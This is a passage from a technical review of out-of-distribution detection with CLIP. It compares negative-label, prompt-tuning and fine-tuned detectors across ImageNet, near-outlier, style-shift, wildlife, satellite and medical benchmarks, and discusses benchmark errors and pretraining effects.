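Jiang and colleagues attribute the success of zero-shot detectors to CLIP's broad pretraining, as do Peng and colleagues. But the fine-tuned detectors also start from a pretrained CLIP, so pretraining can explain the difference only if fine-tuning damages what CLIP has learned.

The NPOS results on scenes fit that idea, since training on ImageNet's classes might weaken CLIP's knowledge of landscapes. Alternatively, a more accurate model might recognise more of the known objects in Places photographs, which the benchmark counts as errors. KNN is evidence against both as general explanations. Its accuracy is 79.6%, yet its FPR95 is 35.62% on SUN and 39.61% on Places, better than untuned MCM on both. KNN's FPR95 is highest on Textures, at 64.35%.

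Miyai and colleagues suggest that language makes the difference, because a score based on image-text similarity is less likely than the final layer of a trained classifier to give an outlier unnaturally high confidence. This explanation doesn't fit the results well either. NPOS uses the text-based MCM score but gained almost nothing in their own run, while Energy uses class scores and did slightly better after fine-tuning.

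A simpler explanation is that classification and outlier detection depend on different comparisons. Learning to tell a husky from an Alaskan malamute raises accuracy, but it doesn't help the model reject a teapot. Negative labels lower FPR95 without changing how the model classifies any image. FPR95 also depends on the choice of score. At the same 79.6% accuracy, it is 42.19% with KNN and 50.20% with ViM, which combines image features with class scores.

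### A comparison under one protocol

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) compares five zero-shot and four few-shot methods on the same tests. One test uses ImageNet as the known classes and combines iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as the outliers. Another uses 91 animal classes from iWildCam, which contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, as the known classes. The few-shot methods in the table used 16 images per class.

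| Method | ImageNet, AUROC | iWildCam, AUROC | iWildCam, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52% | 76.42% | 7.63% |
| NegLabel | 94.83% | 78.74% | 7.63% |
| CoOp | 92.38% | 71.35% | 40.79% |
| LoCoOp | 93.49% | 65.50% | 45.43% |
| NegPrompt | 92.73% | 57.62% | 36.24% |

NegLabel scores highest on ImageNet, followed by CLIPN at 93.76%. LoCoOp, the best few-shot method, is 1.3 points behind NegLabel. The best zero-shot method therefore still beats the best few-shot one when one group runs all the methods, but by much less than in some comparisons that combine results from different papers.

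On iWildCam, LoCoOp is about six times as accurate as untuned CLIP but worse at detection. Noda and colleagues conclude that the extra training makes it harder to detect small differences between known and unknown classes. I doubt this is the main reason. Untuned CLIP has an accuracy of 7.63%, so it can hardly be separating known from unknown species well enough to reach an AUROC of 76% to 79%. The outliers include photographs with no animals, and the untuned detectors may mostly be rejecting those. Separate results for empty photographs and unknown animals would show whether they are.

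On satellite images, LoCoOp raised classification accuracy from 20.14% to 38.57%. It also detected outliers slightly better than MCM, with an AUROC of 55.99% compared with 52.80%, but both detectors were close to chance.

### What counts as zero-shot

CLIPN uses no images of the known classes, but its second text encoder trains on about three million captioned images. The survey by Miyai and colleagues and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* both count it as zero-shot, while *GP-Adapter* (2026) lists it with NPOS among the fine-tuned methods.

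The disagreement extends to methods other than CLIPN. Li and colleagues list EOE, which asks a language model for outlier names, as requiring training, while Miyai and colleagues list it as training-free. The summary table in Miyai and colleagues' survey lists NegPrompt under both zero-shot and few-shot.

Someone who downloads a trained CLIPN needs only class names, so they can use it like any other zero-shot detector. But its extra training data matter when comparing algorithms, because methods that lack those data might also improve with them. Similarly, the test-time method TANL requires no images of the known classes, but it does require a supply of test images. *ClusterMine* describes AdaNeg, another test-time method, as using additional information. Stating the data each method uses avoids the dispute over which methods count as zero-shot.

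### Different pretrained weights

CLIPN and NegPrompt start from weights pretrained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images, while NegLabel and LoCoOp start from OpenAI's weights. The encoders have the same design but were trained on different images.

Wang and colleagues ran most of their baselines on the LAION weights but copied the MCM results from the original paper, which used OpenAI's. CLIPN's 11.64-point lead over MCM therefore reflects the difference in weights as well as the difference in method.

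The highest raw similarity gives a rough idea of how much the weights could matter, because the temperature can't change how this score ranks images. Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 of 69.08% for it on OpenAI's weights, and Jiang and colleagues report 61.25%. Wang and colleagues get 52.49% on the LAION weights. Different prompts may explain part of this gap of 9 to 17 points, but the gap is large enough that CLIPN's lead over MCM could shrink considerably if both used the same weights. CLIPN still beats the best baseline that Wang and colleagues ran on the LAION weights by 21 points, so the method itself clearly helps.

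Later papers copy these mixed results. *FA* (2025), a paper on prompt tuning, reprints Wang and colleagues' LAION results for Energy and two other scores beside an MCM result of 42.63%, which is close to the usual figure for OpenAI's weights. A reader could easily attribute the difference to the scores rather than the weights.

De la Jara and colleagues tested three vision-language models with five scores that use no outlier names. The best score depended on the model in 7 of 13 test settings, so a fair comparison of CLIPN, NegLabel and LoCoOp would run all three on both sets of weights.

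### Combining the approaches

LAPT and KR-NFT, which combine tuning with negative labels, lower FPR95 by only 2 to 3 points compared with NegLabel, although KR-NFT's best version on this test lowers it by about 6. Chen and colleagues' phrases require no training and do better than all of these, so choosing better negative labels has so far helped more than tuning on a few images.

Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, take a different route. They point out that papers on zero-shot detection tend to ignore classification accuracy, and combine three classifiers to improve both:

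- an ordinary classifier trained on the known classes;
- a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors;
- zero-shot CLIP with the class names.

The method averages their probabilities:

$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(p_{\text{trained}}(x) + p_{\text{linear}}(x) + p_{\text{zero-shot}}(x)\big)$$

The class with the highest average probability becomes the label, and that probability can serve as the detection score. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is an alternative score. Suppose the trained classifier gives an outlier a 90% probability of being a goldfish, but the other two classifiers give it 5% each. The average is 33%, so a threshold of 50% would reject the image. If two of the classifiers give a real goldfish a 90% probability of being a goldfish and the third gives it 10%, the average is 63%, and the detector accepts the image.

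The ensemble works only if its three classifiers make different mistakes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the two based on CLIP are generally better with distant outliers, while an ordinary classifier can be strong with near ones. They report better results than earlier methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ensemble requires labelled training data and a second image network, but not negative labels.

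An even simpler combination uses NegLabel to reject outliers and a fine-tuned classifier to label the accepted images. NegLabel's FPR95 would stay at 25.40%, because the classifier doesn't affect which images it rejects. This combination also requires running a second network.

### Which setting suits which user

A fixed set of negative labels is the easiest choice for everyday photographs when the list of class names changes often. It needs no labelled images, and selecting new labels takes only minutes. A test-time method may do better if the detector will see a long stream of images with many outliers.

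A few labelled images per class are worth using if the class names are stable and accuracy matters. LoCoOp improves on zero-shot accuracy by 4.7 points, but its FPR95 is worse than NegLabel's. Tuning is riskier if the classes are likely to change, since untuned NegLabel beat LAPT by about 5 points in Zhu and colleagues' transfer test.

With a full training set, the better method depends on how common outliers are. The fine-tuned model behind KNN mislabels about 126 fewer known images per 1,000 than zero-shot CLIP, while NegLabel accepts 168 fewer outliers per 1,000 than KNN. If a wrong label is as bad as an accepted outlier, and we ignore mislabelled images that a detector rejects anyway, NegLabel with zero-shot labels is better only when there are more than about 75 outliers for every 100 known images. The combined approach can keep both advantages.

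The case for training a detector is strongest in specialist domains. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that a small network trained on textures rejected near outliers much better than zero-shot CLIP did when the known classes were texture categories. Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether CLIPN works on medical or satellite images.

Negative labels can also make detection worse on images unlike familiar photographs. In De la Jara and colleagues' tests, NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower (better) than MCM's on ImageNet, but 38.4 points higher when the known classes were handwritten digits. A user in a specialist field should therefore collect at least a small labelled test set, including some plausible outliers, before choosing a detector.

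## Do the scores hold on harder and more realistic tests?

NegLabel's FPR95 averages 25.40% on the standard ImageNet test but varies widely between datasets. It wrongly accepts 1.91% of the iNaturalist plants and 43.56% of the Textures images. Without iNaturalist, its average would be 33.23%, and its lead over MCM would shrink from 18.5 points to 14.6. Peng and colleagues report a similar gap between the two datasets with a stronger encoder, ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images, where NegLabel scores 1.12% on iNaturalist and 40.46% on Textures.

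### Why plants are easy and scenes are hard

ImageNet has few plant classes, so WordNet's plant names are far from most known names, and NegLabel probably keeps many of them. Jiang and colleagues made the effect visible by testing the two kinds of evidence in NegLabel's score separately. The table shows AUROC.

| Outlier set | Number of matching negative labels | Highest similarity to a known name | Both, as in NegLabel without groups |
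|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 98.97% | 87.75% | 99.30% |
| SUN | 75.98% | 89.10% | 95.06% |
| Places | 62.04% | 88.35% | 90.90% |
| Textures | 75.47% | 82.30% | 89.76% |

The negative labels are enough to detect plants without the known names. For Places, they are only somewhat better than chance, because a photograph of a scene matches only slightly more negative labels than an ordinary ImageNet photograph does.

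Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of things in a scene. A photograph labelled "ocean" may also show a beach and a boat, and CLIP has to represent all of them in a single image vector. If one of them is a known class, the known names get a larger share of the softmax. Similarly, the background of a known-class photograph can match a negative label for scenery. Both effects bring the scores of known images and outliers closer together.

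### Near outliers

The standard outliers are mostly unlike ImageNet's classes. For a harder test, Jiang and colleagues used subsets of ImageNet. ImageNet-10 has ten classes modeled on CIFAR-10's, ImageNet-20 has 20 classes similar to those in ImageNet-10, and ImageNet-100 has 100 classes.

| Known classes | Outliers | MCM, FPR95 | NegLabel, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 6.00% | 5.10% |
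| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 13.04% | 4.60% |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-100 | 2.50% | 1.68% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 60.00% | 40.20% |

The last two rows use the same classes with their roles swapped. With 100 known classes, an outlier has many more chances to resemble one of them.

The last row also contains a benchmark error. According to *NegRefine*, the class "race car" in ImageNet-100 includes photographs identical to some in the ImageNet-10 class "sports car". A detector is right to accept those photographs, but the test counts this as an error. Ansari and colleagues removed "race car" from the known classes, which should have made the test easier. Yet NegLabel's FPR95 in their run was 52.89%, well above the original 40.20%. With ImageNet-20 as the known classes, it was also higher, at 11.60% instead of 4.60%. Something else in the set-up must differ, so NegLabel's 20-point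 lead over MCM, measured within one paper, is more reliable than the 40.20% figure.

Larger tests use all of ImageNet-1k as the known classes, with near outliers from SSB-hard and NINCO. From NegLabel to *TINS*, FPR95 fell by almost three quarters on the standard test but by only a sixth on near outliers. InterNeg, by Xu and colleagues, also does much worse on near outliers, with an FPR95 of 14.04% on the standard test, 60.90% on NINCO and 69.96% on SSB-hard.

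Negative labels don't clearly beat ordinary image classifiers on these outliers either. Zhang and colleagues list an AUROC of 82.16% on near outliers for a classifier that uses no text, compared with 75.18% for NegLabel. The classifier was trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training image, and scored with ASH, which first removes most of the network's activations. TANL reaches 84.53%, but it needs a stream of test images to adapt to.

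A larger encoder helps more here than on the standard test. Ansari and colleagues report that replacing ViT-B/16 with CLIP's ResNet50x64 lowers NegLabel's FPR95 on NINCO from 68.70% to 54.41%. This 14.3-point reduction is larger than the 10.6-point reduction NegLabel achieves over MCM with the original encoder. *NegRefine* reaches 44.68% with ViT-L/14 and 336-pixel images. Telling lookalikes apart evidently depends on how much detail the encoder captures as well as on the word list.

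### Known classes in a new style

A detector should also accept a known object when the picture looks unusual. Jiang and colleagues kept the standard outliers and replaced the known images with four variants of ImageNet. The table shows average FPR95.

| Known images | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 43.93% | 25.40% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 55.61% | 29.77% |
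| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 70.13% | 27.42% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, toys and so on) | 76.72% | 20.63% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassify) | 80.88% | 43.23% |

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch have the same class names as ImageNet, so the outliers' scores don't change. FPR95 rises only because the known images score lower, so the threshold must be lower to accept 95% of them. ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, which probably explains why NegLabel does better on it than on ordinary ImageNet.

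Jiang and colleagues attribute NegLabel's robustness to the sum over all the known names. MCM gives a high score only when one name stands out, but an unusual picture often matches several related names about equally well. The following example uses three known dog breeds, one negative label and a temperature of 0.01.

| Image | Similarity to the known names | Similarity to the negative label | Share of all known names | Share of the best known name |
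|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a husky | 0.29, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| Sketch of a husky | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

CLIP can't identify the breed in the sketch, but it still scores all three breeds higher than the negative label. The sum of the breeds' shares reflects this, while the highest single breed's share drops by two thirds.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of summing over the known names, because MCM also lacks negative labels. Running NegLabel's score on the sketches with only the best-matching known name in the numerator would show how much the sum contributes.

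NegLabel performs worse when the style of the known images changes. When Zhang and colleagues added ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and digitally corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) to the known images, its FPR95 rose from 23.73% to 33.30% on distant outliers and from 69.45% to 76.25% on near ones.

### Splitting ImageNet against itself

Tests with SSB-hard and NINCO take the known images and the outliers from different datasets. Noda and colleagues warn that this can bring in unintended differences in style or image quality, which could affect the results. They avoid it in ImageNet-X by taking both groups from ImageNet-1k:

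1. They group the 1,000 classes by their immediate parent category in WordNet, which gives 558 groups.
2. They split each group in half, so that "dalmatian" is a known class and "Great Pyrenees" an outlier.
3. They combine the halves into 500 known classes and 500 outlier classes, with 25,000 test images on each side.

The 1,000 classes are divided into 558 groups, so at least 116 classes must be alone in their group. This means that not every outlier is closely related to a known class.

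Their second benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, applies the same split to ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. The style now varies among the outliers as well as the known images, so an unusual style doesn't identify an image as an outlier. The table shows AUROC, with iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O combined in the first column and SSB-hard and NINCO combined in the second.

| Method | Distant outliers | Near outliers | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
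|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52% | 63.72% | 74.32% | 68.83% |
| GL-MCM | 92.08% | 67.43% | 75.36% | 70.79% |
| NegLabel | 94.83% | 70.44% | 72.15% | 68.50% |
| EOE | 93.11% | 67.85% | 77.07% | 71.76% |
| CLIPN | 93.76% | 82.51% | 77.08% | 69.81% |
| CoOp | 92.38% | 67.54% | 76.63% | 69.41% |
| LoCoOp | 93.49% | 67.77% | 73.74% | 68.40% |
| NegPrompt | 92.73% | 76.91% | 80.95% | 75.14% |
| ID-like prompts | 90.35% | 60.43% | 67.42% | 62.28% |

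(The ID-like prompts had one training image per class, while the other tuned methods had 16.)

NegLabel ranks first on distant outliers but eighth of nine on ImageNet-X, behind MCM. One probable cause is that it selects negative words far from the known names. It measures this by the 5th percentile of a word's distances to those names, which with 500 names is roughly the distance to the 25th-nearest. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and about half should be known classes here, so "Great Pyrenees" is close to well over 25 known names and is unlikely to be selected.

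The other is the sum that helped with the sketch. A photograph of an unlisted dog breed can have the same similarities as the sketch of a husky (0.25 to each of three known breeds and 0.23 to the negative label). The sum gives both images 0.96, so no threshold on it can accept the sketch and reject the unlisted breed. A score based on the best name gives both 0.32, which is better for the unlisted breed and worse for the sketch.

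NegPrompt does best on both new benchmarks. Its negative prompts contain the names of the known classes, which keeps them close to those classes, and it scores an image by the known class it matches best. Zhu and colleagues reported that NegPrompt transfers poorly, but this result shows that it can do well when it is tuned on images of the same classes it has to recognise.

The ranking of methods hardly changes between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Noda and colleagues conclude that tuning on a few images makes detectors more sensitive to style, but the evidence is weak. The tuned methods lose 5.9 points of AUROC on average, compared with 5.3 for the zero-shot methods, and CLIPN loses the most, at 7.3 points. NegLabel loses the least, at 3.7 points, which fits its results on sketches.

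Some images labeled as outliers in ImageNet-X probably contain a known object, because ImageNet photographs often show objects from more than one class. Noda and colleagues report no check for this.

### Known objects among the outliers

Places and Textures are not the only older test sets that contain known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues found them in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they could judge, compared with 4.9% for OpenImage-O. SSB-hard and its easier companion set include classes such as "rainbow lorikeet", even though "lorikeet" is an ImageNet class.

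A better model can score worse when the outlier images contain objects from known classes. In one example, a vision transformer recognises a pole beside a desert road and accepts the photograph, since "pole" is a known class. A weaker ResNet-50 misses the pole and rejects the photograph, which is scored as correct.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let $c$ be the share of images with a known object, $a$ the share of those images that the detector accepts, and $f$ its FPR95 on the true outliers. The measured value is

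$$\text{FPR95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

For Textures, $c$ is about 0.256 and NegLabel's measured FPR95 is 43.56%. This puts $f$ at about 24% if NegLabel accepts every image with a known object, and about 59% if it rejects them all. We can't tell from the benchmark alone which figure is closer to the true value.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO by inspecting every image themselves, with a model's five best guesses on screen as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed any image that showed, or might show, an object from one of these classes. They interpreted class definitions broadly, excluding the Sumatran orangutan as an outlier because ImageNet's class includes the general word "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. They accepted the northern elephant seal because it has no visible ears and is therefore not a sea lion. *Revisiting Logit Distributions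 for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

The errors don't explain NegLabel's advantage over MCM. On the four cleaner sets that Ansari and colleagues chose, NegLabel averages 35.11% and MCM 52.59%. That lead of 17.5 points is close to the 18.5 points on the standard test. The errors also don't explain why near outliers are hard. TANL accepts 62.51% of SSB-hard, some of it correctly, but it also accepts 57.61% of NINCO, where people have checked every image.

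### Wildlife cameras, satellites and medical scans

Noda and colleagues' third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses images from real applications. It has wildlife photographs, some from new camera locations, and satellite images, some from later years. In both sets, a random half of the classes is known.

The methods rank very differently on the wildlife photographs than on ImageNet-X. NegLabel is first and NegPrompt last, while EOE and CLIPN, which did well on ImageNet-X, reach an AUROC of only 62.71% and 61.60%. Some of the outliers are photographs without any animal, which may partly explain the difference. On satellite images, all nine methods score between 51.37% and 56.44%, close to guessing.

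In the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, the known images are chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and healthy people. NegLabel accepts only 0.56% of hand X-rays but every CT scan. AdaNeg also accepts every CT scan, yet its AUROC on them is 93.48%. This could happen if about 6.5% of the chest X-rays scored below every CT scan and the rest scored above them all. AUROC would then be about 93.5%, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the chest X-rays would have to accept some of that low-scoring group, and therefore every CT scan. In that case, a hospital willing to send 7% of its chest X-rays for manual review could reject all the CT scans.

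Even this test is easy in one respect, because the outliers are a different type of scan or show a different part of the body. A chest X-ray showing an unlisted disease would be a much nearer outlier.

### Does the dictionary give the answers away?

WordNet is so large that it may contain the names of the test outliers. NegLabel would then have some of the information that makes the candidate-label method an oracle. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the corpus is large enough, and they add that developers who can guess the likely outliers are free to put those names on the list.

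Their position is reasonable within limits, since NegLabel chooses its words without using information about the outliers, and anyone can use the same dictionary. Having an outlier class's name in the dictionary also doesn't ensure good detection. ImageNet's classes are WordNet entries, so the dictionary covers the outlier classes of ImageNet-X, but NegLabel still does worse there than MCM. SSB-hard's classes also come from WordNet, and NegLabel does poorly on near outliers. In both tests, the most useful names are close to the known ones, so NegLabel is likely to discard them.

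The objection is stronger for distant outliers, since NegLabel's FPR95 on iNaturalist is no longer low when a list of common English words replaces WordNet. A direct test would be to delete the outliers' names and their close synonyms from WordNet and select the negative labels again. If related plant names worked almost as well, having the outliers' exact names in WordNet would matter little.

Some outliers have no obvious name. Bitterwolf and colleagues made synthetic images to test for specific weaknesses, including some that might matter when a camera fails. Many of the detectors they tried did poorly on these supposedly easy images, especially those that did well on natural photographs. None of the detectors they tried used negative labels, but a longer list of them is unlikely to help much with a picture that nobody would describe by naming an object.

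## Does broad pretraining remove the need for collected outliers?

Outlier exposure gives a classifier examples of things outside its classes. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million captioned images, and most of them show things outside any one user's list of classes. It has already learned what ferns and icebergs look like, so perhaps a detector only needs the words to use this knowledge. NegLabel's results fit this view, since even random dictionary words improved on MCM.

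### How few outlier images are enough

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) argued early on that detectors need few or no collected outliers. Their main test treats one class of a dataset as known and the rest as outliers, then repeats this for every class. The detector trains on images of the known class and on auxiliary outliers from another collection that excludes the test classes.

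On 30 ImageNet classes, an ordinary two-way classifier reached an average AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier method. About 256 random outlier images were enough to beat that earlier method.

With fewer than about 32 outliers, a different loss did better. For an image with network output $\phi(x)$, the loss is

$$\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 \ \text{ if } x \text{ is known}, \qquad -\log\big(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}\big)\ \text{ if } x \text{ is an outlier}$$

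This loss pulls known images towards the origin and pushes outliers away, so the accepted region stays compact even where there are no outliers near its edge. With a single outlier image, it reached 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes, compared with 75.5% for the ordinary classifier.

Those results are for the best possible image, which Liznerski and colleagues found with an evolutionary search that maximised AUROC on the test itself. Choosing an image this way requires already having the test outliers. With the worst image, the ordinary classifier scored 26.3%, far below chance.

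They also used CLIP with no training images at all. Let $s_1$ be an image's similarity to "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and $s_2$ its similarity to "a photo of something". The outlier score is

$$\frac{e^{100 s_2}}{e^{100 s_1}+e^{100 s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{100(s_1-s_2)}}$$

The prompt "A photo of something" acts as a single, general-purpose negative label. The table compares the AUROC of the detector that uses this prompt, a classifier trained from scratch with outliers, and CLIP fine-tuned on known images and outliers.

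| Known class from | Trained from scratch | CLIP, no images | CLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 97.7% | 99.88% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Bird species | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Textures | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Small grey pictures of clothing | 86.4% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

On ImageNet and birds, outlier images add almost nothing to CLIP's performance. They seem to matter more for digits, but the fine-tuned model also trained on images of the known classes. A detector trained from scratch on known digits alone reached 97.6%, so the improvement probably came from training on digits rather than on outliers. The claim that untuned CLIP set a record on CIFAR-10 holds only among methods that don't use outlier images, because two earlier methods that used them had reached 98.9% and 99.1%.

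A test with one known class is also fairly easy. When Liznerski and colleagues instead treated one class as the outlier and all the others as known, the detectors trained from scratch needed more outlier images. A detector for ImageNet-1k has 1,000 known classes, so the figure of 256 may not apply to it.

### What predicts detection

*Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 pretrained models on four benchmarks. Two benchmarks used ImageNet as the known classes, with ImageNet-O or NINCO as the outliers. The other two used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with each dataset serving once as the known classes and once as the outliers. The detector scored each image by its highest cosine similarity to any training image of the known classes, and used no class names or outliers.

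Among the CLIP models, classification accuracy explained at least 92% of the variation in outlier-detection AUROC on every benchmark. Accuracy here means how often the 20 most similar training images gave the right class. A user could therefore choose a promising CLIP model without any outliers to test it on.

This is consistent with the finding that fine-tuning can raise accuracy without improving detection. The 25 models differ in size and pretraining, which can affect both accuracy and detection, whereas fine-tuning trains one model to separate the known classes from each other.

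The next table shows AUROC for ViT-G, the largest CLIP model tested, which has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images.

| Information about the known classes | ImageNet-O | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Names only | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| Names and unlabelled images | 91.4% | 88.7% |
| Labelled images | 92.9% | 90.4% |

For the third row, CLIP assigns each training image to the best-matching class name, and a linear classifier then learns from these assignments. All four detectors work without collected outliers. But even the one that uses labelled images accepts 49.35% of NINCO images at the usual threshold, so detection still has much room for improvement after pretraining on this scale.

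NegLabel's default word list can also make detection worse when the encoder is stronger. *ClusterMine* tested a larger CLIP model, ViT-H, on six outlier sets. MCM, which uses only the names of the known classes, averaged an FPR95 of 35.22%, while NegLabel's 10,000 words raised it to 42.19%. The words helped only on the iNaturalist plants, where FPR95 fell from 16.15% to 2.46%.

The problem seems to come more from selecting distant words than from using words at all. With the known names as positives and, apparently, all the remaining WordNet words as negatives, FPR95 was 32.00%. *ClusterMine*'s own method reached 25.26% without being given the known names. It groups unlabelled training images into 4,000 clusters and chooses a word for each cluster by a vote across its images. It then uses the chosen words as the known names and the rest of the dictionary as negatives.

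### A word list is also a collection

Negative labels remove the need to collect outlier images, but they still depend on a dictionary that people compiled. Two of the outlier sets in *ClusterMine*'s test, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, consist of images from ImageNet-21K. The ImageNet-21K classes come from WordNet, so the dictionary already contains the names of these outlier classes.

The choice of corpus affects *ClusterMine* too. Its average AUROC was highest, at 94.66%, with the 20,000 or so ImageNet-21K class names, and fell to 92.90% with a general list of about 270,000 words. Part of the gap came from known classes whose names were missing from the general list, and adding those names by hand raised the AUROC to 94.10%.

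CLIPN's "no" prompts likewise depend on auxiliary captions. Generic words still work less well than the true outlier names, as the oracle result showed.

### Adding outlier images to CLIP

In their survey, Li and colleagues write that outlier exposure generally gives better results because the detector has more information to train on. They are discussing detectors that work from images alone. For CLIP with negative labels, the closest test is SynOOD, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It makes its own outliers from photographs of the known classes:

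1. A multimodal language model lists what else is in the photograph. For a panda, this might be bamboo, a leaf and a railing.
2. An image generator redraws the photograph using those words as its prompt.
3. An ordinary ImageNet classifier scores the result, and the gradient of that score adjusts the generator's starting noise. Three rounds of this gradually replace the panda with its surroundings.
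4. CLIP matches each new image to a negative label. Training then adjusts an extra layer after the image encoder and, separately, the text vectors of about half the negative labels.

(As printed, the loss in step 3 would make the image look more like a known class. The description says the opposite, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

The resulting image keeps the style and setting of the original but not its subject. SynOOD uses 50,000 of these images, each paired with a known-class image. The table shows FPR95 for different versions on the standard ImageNet test.

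| Synthetic outliers | Extra layer only | Extra layer and adjusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (NegLabel) | 25.40% | 25.40% |
| Pictures generated from the negative labels | 22.59% | 21.93% |
| Altered photographs of known classes | 17.29% | 14.27% |

Turning the negative labels into pictures helps only a little, perhaps because CLIP already encodes roughly what those words look like. The altered photographs help much more, so the useful information seems to be what a known-class photograph looks like without its subject. LoCoOp is designed to get the same information from the background of the original photograph.

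The gain is uneven, however. FPR95 hardly changes on SUN, where it is 20.46%, but falls from 35.59% to 12.12% on Places, the other scene collection. Nearly every other method in the paper's comparison has a higher FPR95 on Places than on SUN, and the paper doesn't explain the reversal. As with TINS, such a low FPR95 on Places probably means that the detector also rejects many images containing a known object. Excluding Places reduces SynOOD's average improvement over NegLabel from 11.1 points to 7.0.

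The synthetic images also improved detection only slightly for the outliers they were designed to resemble, lowering FPR95 from 74.74% to 71.68% on a mixture of near outliers. An image of a panda's enclosure without the panda looks similar to a photograph of the panda, but it doesn't teach the model to tell a panda from another bear. LAPT, which trains on images of other named things, improved more on near outliers.

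Generated images can also serve as a source of names. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MM-OOD, which shows a multimodal model either a known-class image or a generated outlier and asks it for outlier classes. CLIP then uses the suggested names with EOE's score. With birds, cars, food or pets as the known classes, the average FPR95 was 1.43%, compared with 1.65% for names suggested from text alone and 1.59% for MaxLogit, which uses no outlier names. The extra images are hardly worth using for such distant outliers, though they halved FPR95 on food, from 2.22% to 1.12%.

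### Does CLIP detect outliers because it has seen them before?

If CLIP rejects ferns because its training data contained ferns, it might fail on something it has never seen. Liznerski and colleagues raise this worry about pretrained models in general. They point to OpenAI's finding that removing images that overlap with the test sets hardly changed CLIP's results on average. But that check tested classification and left other pictures of the same kinds of things in the training data.

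In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined whether familiarity can instead make outliers harder to reject. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k and trained only a new final layer to classify CIFAR-10. The familiar outliers were new photographs from 30 ImageNet classes, and the unfamiliar ones included small, low-resolution scenes. The table shows two of the ResNet-50 networks, one pretrained with class labels and one without (MoCo v2).

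| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Unfamiliar scenes, AUROC | Familiar classes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 90.73% | 90.34% | 95.77% |
| Without labels | 90.42% | 87.57% | 69.39% |

Familiar outliers were easier to detect after pretraining with labels and much harder after pretraining without them. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the networks arrange images. Pretraining with labels packs each class into a tight group, which tends to stay outside the regions of the new known classes. Without labels, the images of a class are more scattered, and some land inside those regions.

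CLIP with a new final layer also had a low AUROC, 61.06%, on the same 30 classes. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to familiarity too, but they count every outlier set in their CLIP test as familiar. With no unfamiliar set for comparison, the low AUROC could have another cause. The test also omits the text encoder, so it is weak evidence about NegLabel or MCM, where a familiar outlier can match its own name.

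The remedy ignores the final layer and measures the distance to the nearest known training images. This raised MoCo v2 from 69.39% to 100.00%. The perfect score may partly reflect image quality, because enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures are blurry and ImageNet photographs are sharp. With the ordinary photographs of Caltech-101 as the known images, the score still rose 11 points, from 85.36% to 96.36%.

Results from Adaloglou and colleagues suggest that pretraining on the outlier classes can help a great deal when it includes labels. They trained a linear classifier on each of three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the classes of ImageNet-O. These networks reached an AUROC of 94.9% to 95.8% on ImageNet-O, while the far larger CLIP ViT-G reached 92.9%. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, their results fell to between 85.8% and 92.1%, as one would expect if they had partly forgotten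 the other classes.

On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the order reversed, and the three networks got 89.2% to 93.0% while CLIP got 96.3%. This fits the familiarity explanation, but ImageNet-21K also includes ImageNet's known classes, and pretraining on those must help too. In effect, pretraining on labelled images of the outlier classes is outlier exposure at an earlier stage of training.

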